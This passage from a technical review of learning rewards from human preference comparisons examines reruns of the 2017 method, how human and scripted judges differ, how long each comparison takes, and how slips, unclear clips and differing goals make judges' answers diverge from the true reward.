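| Opening a cabinet | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.325 | 0.040 | 1.000 |
| Turning an object in a hand | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 11.532 |

Every score is the best of five experiments, so a typical run would do worse. With 1,500 comparisons, more than twice the number used in 2017, PrefPPO's best score was still only 41% of Eureka's on Ant and 15% on Humanoid. Pole balancing was so easy that 49 comparisons were enough.

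Ten times as many comparisons barely improved the scores of the two running robots, and the score for opening a cabinet fell by 88%. Chance or some other part of the method probably limited these runs, as in the 2018 games where extra comparisons lowered the score. PEBBLE scored 9.36 on Ant with 1,500 comparisons from the same kind of judge, about twice PrefPPO's score, so the judge's answers contained enough information to train a robot to run much better.

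One likely limit is that Yu and colleagues had the judge compare whole episodes instead of short clips, because episodes in IsaacGym vary in length and cutting them into equal clips did not work well. Each answer then covers far more behavior than a clip of one or two seconds, which makes it harder for the reward model to learn which moments decided the choice.

Unequal lengths cause a further problem. A constant c added to the reward of every timestep cancels out between clips of equal length, as in 2017. With episodes of n₁ and n₂ timesteps, the same constant changes the difference between the predicted totals by

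$$c\,(n_1 - n_2)$$

If a running robot's episode ends when it falls, longer episodes will usually have earned more true reward, so the program will usually choose them. The reward model can then predict most of its choices correctly by giving every timestep the same positive reward. An agent trained on that reward learns to stay upright for as long as possible, but not to run. This explanation would fit the low scores of the two running robots, but Yu and colleagues don't test it.

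The ICPL runs use the 2017 preference formula, train an ensemble of reward models and select pairs on which those models disagree. They differ from the 2017 experiments in the simulator, the tasks, the policy algorithm, the initial exploration and the length of the behavior the judge compares. They test how one adaptation of the method performs with more comparisons, so their low scores at 1,500 comparisons are not evidence against the original figure of 700.

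## How people's comparisons differ from simulated ones in later studies

Programs judged most of the comparisons in these reruns. Converting the results into hours of human work requires knowing how well a simulated judge substitutes for a person. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found human comparisons only slightly less effective than perfect synthetic ones on most tasks. Later studies suggest that no single conversion ratio applies in every case. In one, human answers worked about as well as scripted ones for two methods and much better for a third. In another, ten people trained robots that scored about half as much as robots trained by a simulated judge, although the conditions differed.

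### The same methods with human and scripted answers

An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, trained three methods on human comparisons and then on answers from a script that always picks the clip with more true reward. All three methods learn from a fixed set of recordings, with no comparisons of the agent's current behavior. The speed at which comparisons are made therefore can't affect the result, whereas in the 2017 Atari runs it was one possible reason why human feedback worked less well than simulated feedback.

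Two of the methods fit the kind of reward model used in *Preference Transformer* and then train a policy on its predictions, one with the IQL algorithm and the other with CQL. The third, DPPO, moves the policy's actions toward those in the preferred clips and has no reward model. In the table, random behavior scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Method | Running and walking robots, human answers | Robot hand with a pen, human answers | Kitchen tasks, human answers | Average with scripted answers |
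|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | 78.8 | 75.7 | 51.0 | Similar |
| Reward model with IQL | 67.8 | 48.0 | 44.1 | Similar |
| Reward model with CQL | 62.2 | 25.0 | 13.2 | Much lower |

The script's answers contained no mistakes, yet the CQL version performed much worse with them than with human answers, and the other two versions gained no clear advantage. An and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat human and scripted judges as interchangeable. They don't explain why only one method changed, and they give the scripted scores only as averages in a chart. Chance may account for part of the drop, because the CQL version's scores varied widely with human answers. On one set of Hopper recordings, they averaged 49, with a standard deviation of 22 across five runs.

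The authors judged the Half-Cheetah clips themselves and collected new comparisons for the kitchen tasks. For the other robots, they used human comparisons released with *Preference Transformer*. Each set had 100 to 500 comparisons. All five runs behind each score apparently used the same comparisons, so the variation between runs reflects chance in training rather than differences between judges.

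The written guidelines suggest one way the human answers could have been more useful. In the kitchen tasks, the robot earns reward only for completing steps such as opening the microwave, so if neither clip shows a completed step, the script scores them equally. A person following the guidelines would prefer the clip where the robot was working on a required step. Human judges similarly credited partial progress in the 2017 Enduro run. But this wouldn't explain why two of the methods did just as well with the script.

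### Ten experts and the 2017 instructions for Hopper

Kompatscher and colleagues had ten people train the one-legged Hopper, one of the original tasks. All had at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning, and each trained the robot twice, once by comparing pairs of clips and once by comparing groups. The instructions closely followed those given to the 2017 contractors. Participants were told to judge clips first by movement to the right and to use the height of the robot's center to decide near-ties.

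After half an hour of practice, each participant gave 21 minutes of feedback with each tool, in seven rounds of three minutes. The models retrained for about two minutes after each round. The study had ten human runs per tool, while the 2017 experiments had one per task.

The paper also reports five runs on Hopper, each with 400 answers from simulated judges. These judges chose based on the true reward plus noise, so they sometimes made mistakes too.

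| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons recorded in 21 minutes | — | 86.7% more than with pairs |
| Participants' answers that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average score, ten participants | 648 | 1,043 |
| Average score, simulated judge | 1,221 | 2,053 |

Comparing groups gave the better policy in seven of the ten cases, but with so few participants the difference in average score was not statistically significant. The group tool recorded about 187 comparisons for every 100 recorded with pairs. About 167 of the 187 agreed with the true reward, compared with about 87 of the 100, so the group tool produced more wrong comparisons but nearly twice as many right ones.

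With both tools, the participants' robots scored about half as much as the simulated judge's. That gap is wider than "slightly less effective" suggests, but human judgment isn't the only possible cause. The participants' models were retrained for only about 14 minutes in total, and the simulated runs may have trained for much longer. In the group condition, the simulated judge also used the true rewards to find groups worth comparing, ranging from very bad to very good behavior. The participants had to find such groups by eye, and did so for only about a third of their comparisons, taking the rest from the software's suggestions.

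### How long an answer takes

Kompatscher and colleagues plot each participant's number of comparisons, but in the text they give only the average difference between the tools. If the participants compared pairs as fast as the 2017 contractors, at 3 to 5 seconds each, they made 252 to 420 comparisons in 21 minutes. With groups, they would then have recorded 470 to 784, or one every 1.6 to 2.7 seconds.

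The researchers' own runs with the group tool work out to one comparison every two seconds for the double backflip, every 3.5 seconds for Half-Cheetah's standing and sitting, and every 3.9 seconds for Walker's splits. These rates include the time spent looking for groups, but each decision about two groups counts as several comparisons.

People took longer in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026). The task was to drive a car around a track without touching the grass. A network first learned to imitate the driving game from recordings, and a person drove inside this simulator for about five minutes. The software then cut the drives into clips of 20 timesteps for a judge to compare.

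| Task | Judge | Seconds per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and Atari, 2017 | Contractors | 3–5 |
| Atari, 2018 | Contractors | 4.8 |
| Level driving in Enduro, rebuilt in 2018 (first batch) | One person | About 7 |
| Car racing, 2026 | First labeler | 7.1 |
| Car racing, 2026 | Second labeler | 6.4 |

The paper doesn't identify its labelers. The first labeler's times had a standard deviation of 6.5 seconds, almost as large as the average, which implies many quick answers and some very slow ones. Also asking about each clip's safety raised the average to 7.9 seconds, and adding potholes and other cars to the track raised it to 9.1. At 7.1 seconds per comparison, the 2017 budget of 700 comparisons would take 83 minutes, and the Atari budget of 5,500 would take nearly 11 hours. Other projects therefore can't assume their labelers will work at the 2017 speed.

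Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested a simpler kind of feedback, in which the person labels single moments as good, unsafe or neutral. Each label took 1.7 seconds, so 500 labels take 14 minutes, while 500 comparisons take an hour. The researchers therefore plotted their results against feedback time instead of the number of answers. Beyond 20 minutes of feedback, enough for about 170 comparisons or 720 labels, agents trained on comparisons drove considerably better than agents trained on labels for the same amount of human time. The researchers gave each trained model ten test drives, but the paper doesn't report repeating the training, so these results may depend on single training runs.

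### Volunteers who could see the true reward

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a rough reward formula, such as the distance between a robot's hand and an object, and learns a correction to it from comparisons. In a test with people, five volunteers taught a simulated robot arm to open a window. Each run used 400 comparisons, and the results cover five seeds. The method learned faster than PEBBLE, which learned the whole reward from the volunteers' answers.

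The researchers show an example pair of clips and report that most volunteers chose the clip with the lower true reward in comparisons like it. They explain that a movement that earns many points can look clumsy or roundabout to a person. They don't report how often this happened, so there is no rate to compare with the 12.8% for Hopper.

The interface displayed each clip's total true reward above the animation. The volunteers had a button for ties, but the researchers asked them to avoid it and to use the totals when they couldn't decide. A volunteer who chose the clip with the lower total probably did so on purpose, since both totals were visible. But volunteers who had no opinion about a pair could choose by the totals. Their answers overall therefore probably agreed with the true reward more often than their unaided judgments would have. A task without a reward function would have no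 totals to display.

Cao and colleagues didn't report a scripted judge for the window task, so their experiment can't show how many scripted comparisons would be as useful as one human comparison. It does show that people sometimes disagree with the coded reward.

### Slips, unclear clips and different goals

A person's answer can contradict the true reward because the person makes a mistake, the clips are unclear, or the person wants something the reward leaves out. Collecting more comparisons helps with some of these causes more than others.

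**Slips** are wrong answers to questions that the judge could have answered correctly. They reduce the information in each answer, as in the backflip calculation. If a judge errs at the same rate on every pair, an answer that would have carried 1 bit carries 0.71 bits at an error rate of 5%, 0.53 at 10% and 0.45 at 12.8%. Slips at these rates could therefore make a human comparison worth roughly half to 70% of a synthetic one, which covers much of the range found in 2017. A uniform error rate is the worst case, because errors remove less information if they fall mainly on close pairs. More answers can make up for slips that are independent of each other.

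Some methods tolerate errors in the comparisons much better than others. Cao and colleagues reversed 10% of a script's answers at random while training a robot to press a button. An agent that learned from comparisons alone succeeded 16% of the time, and one that also had a rough formula succeeded 99%. With 15% reversed, the success rates fell to 2% and 46%.

It also matters which answers are wrong. In the car-racing study, every method eventually failed as the researchers reversed more answers about pairs in which a car left the road. The version that also used answers about safety held up fairly well against errors of up to 10%, and it still drove fairly well when 60% of the answers about two safely driven clips were wrong. The researchers could catch obvious oversights by comparing each answer with the predictions of several reward models trained on answers they had already checked.

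**Unclear clips** leave the judge without a reliable answer. Kazantzidis and colleagues had a second labeler go through the same 600 pairs as the first:

| Type of pair | Both gave the same answer | Different answers | Only one skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car leaves the road in at least one clip | 287 | 6 | 32 |
| Both cars stay on the road | 75 | 22 | 6 |

Both labelers skipped the remaining 172 pairs. For 35% of all pairs, at least one labeler skipped the comparison, partly because the learned simulator had produced distorted images. When both answered, they disagreed on 28 pairs, or 7%. The researchers attributed the 22 disagreements about safe driving to debatable cases, and the other six to oversights or debatable cases.

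These numbers describe disagreement between two people, not between people and the true reward. The disagreement might have been greater without the option to skip. Asking more people about a pair of clips adds little if none of them can tell what happened. Longer clips or a replay button may help more. Short clips may also have been the problem with Q*bert in 2017.

When labelers have different goals, their disagreements can look as if they came from unclear clips. Several of the debatable pairs showed a car driving close to the grass. The second labeler mostly treated this as safe, while the first labeler called it unsafe or skipped the pair. The agent trained on the second labeler's answers went near the edge of the road slightly more often, though it still stayed off the grass. Its score was not significantly different, so the score alone would not have revealed that the two people had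 taught slightly different ways of driving.

Instructions can create the same kind of disagreement. A Hopper participant who chose the higher of two robots in a near-tie followed the rules, but the lower robot may have earned slightly more reward. Some of the 12.8% "mistakes" may therefore have been correct answers to the researchers' question. Such differences can be useful, as with the Ant rule that put standing before speed.

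A person can also want the behavior the reward is meant to encourage but judge a clip differently. The 2017 formula adds up reward over the whole clip, and Christiano and colleagues note that this could be read as assuming people don't care when something happens in it. An and colleagues doubt that people judge this way, because people may concentrate on one part of a clip and ignore the rest. If a robot runs well and stumbles at the end, a viewer may rate the clip lower than its total reward would suggest.

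More answers from the same person can't remove a difference in goals, so it helps to know why the person's answers differ from the simulated ones. Showing a judge some of the same pairs again, without the score, could separate the causes. The judge would usually correct a slip the second time but repeat a deliberate preference. If the clips were unclear, the second answer would often be little better than a guess.
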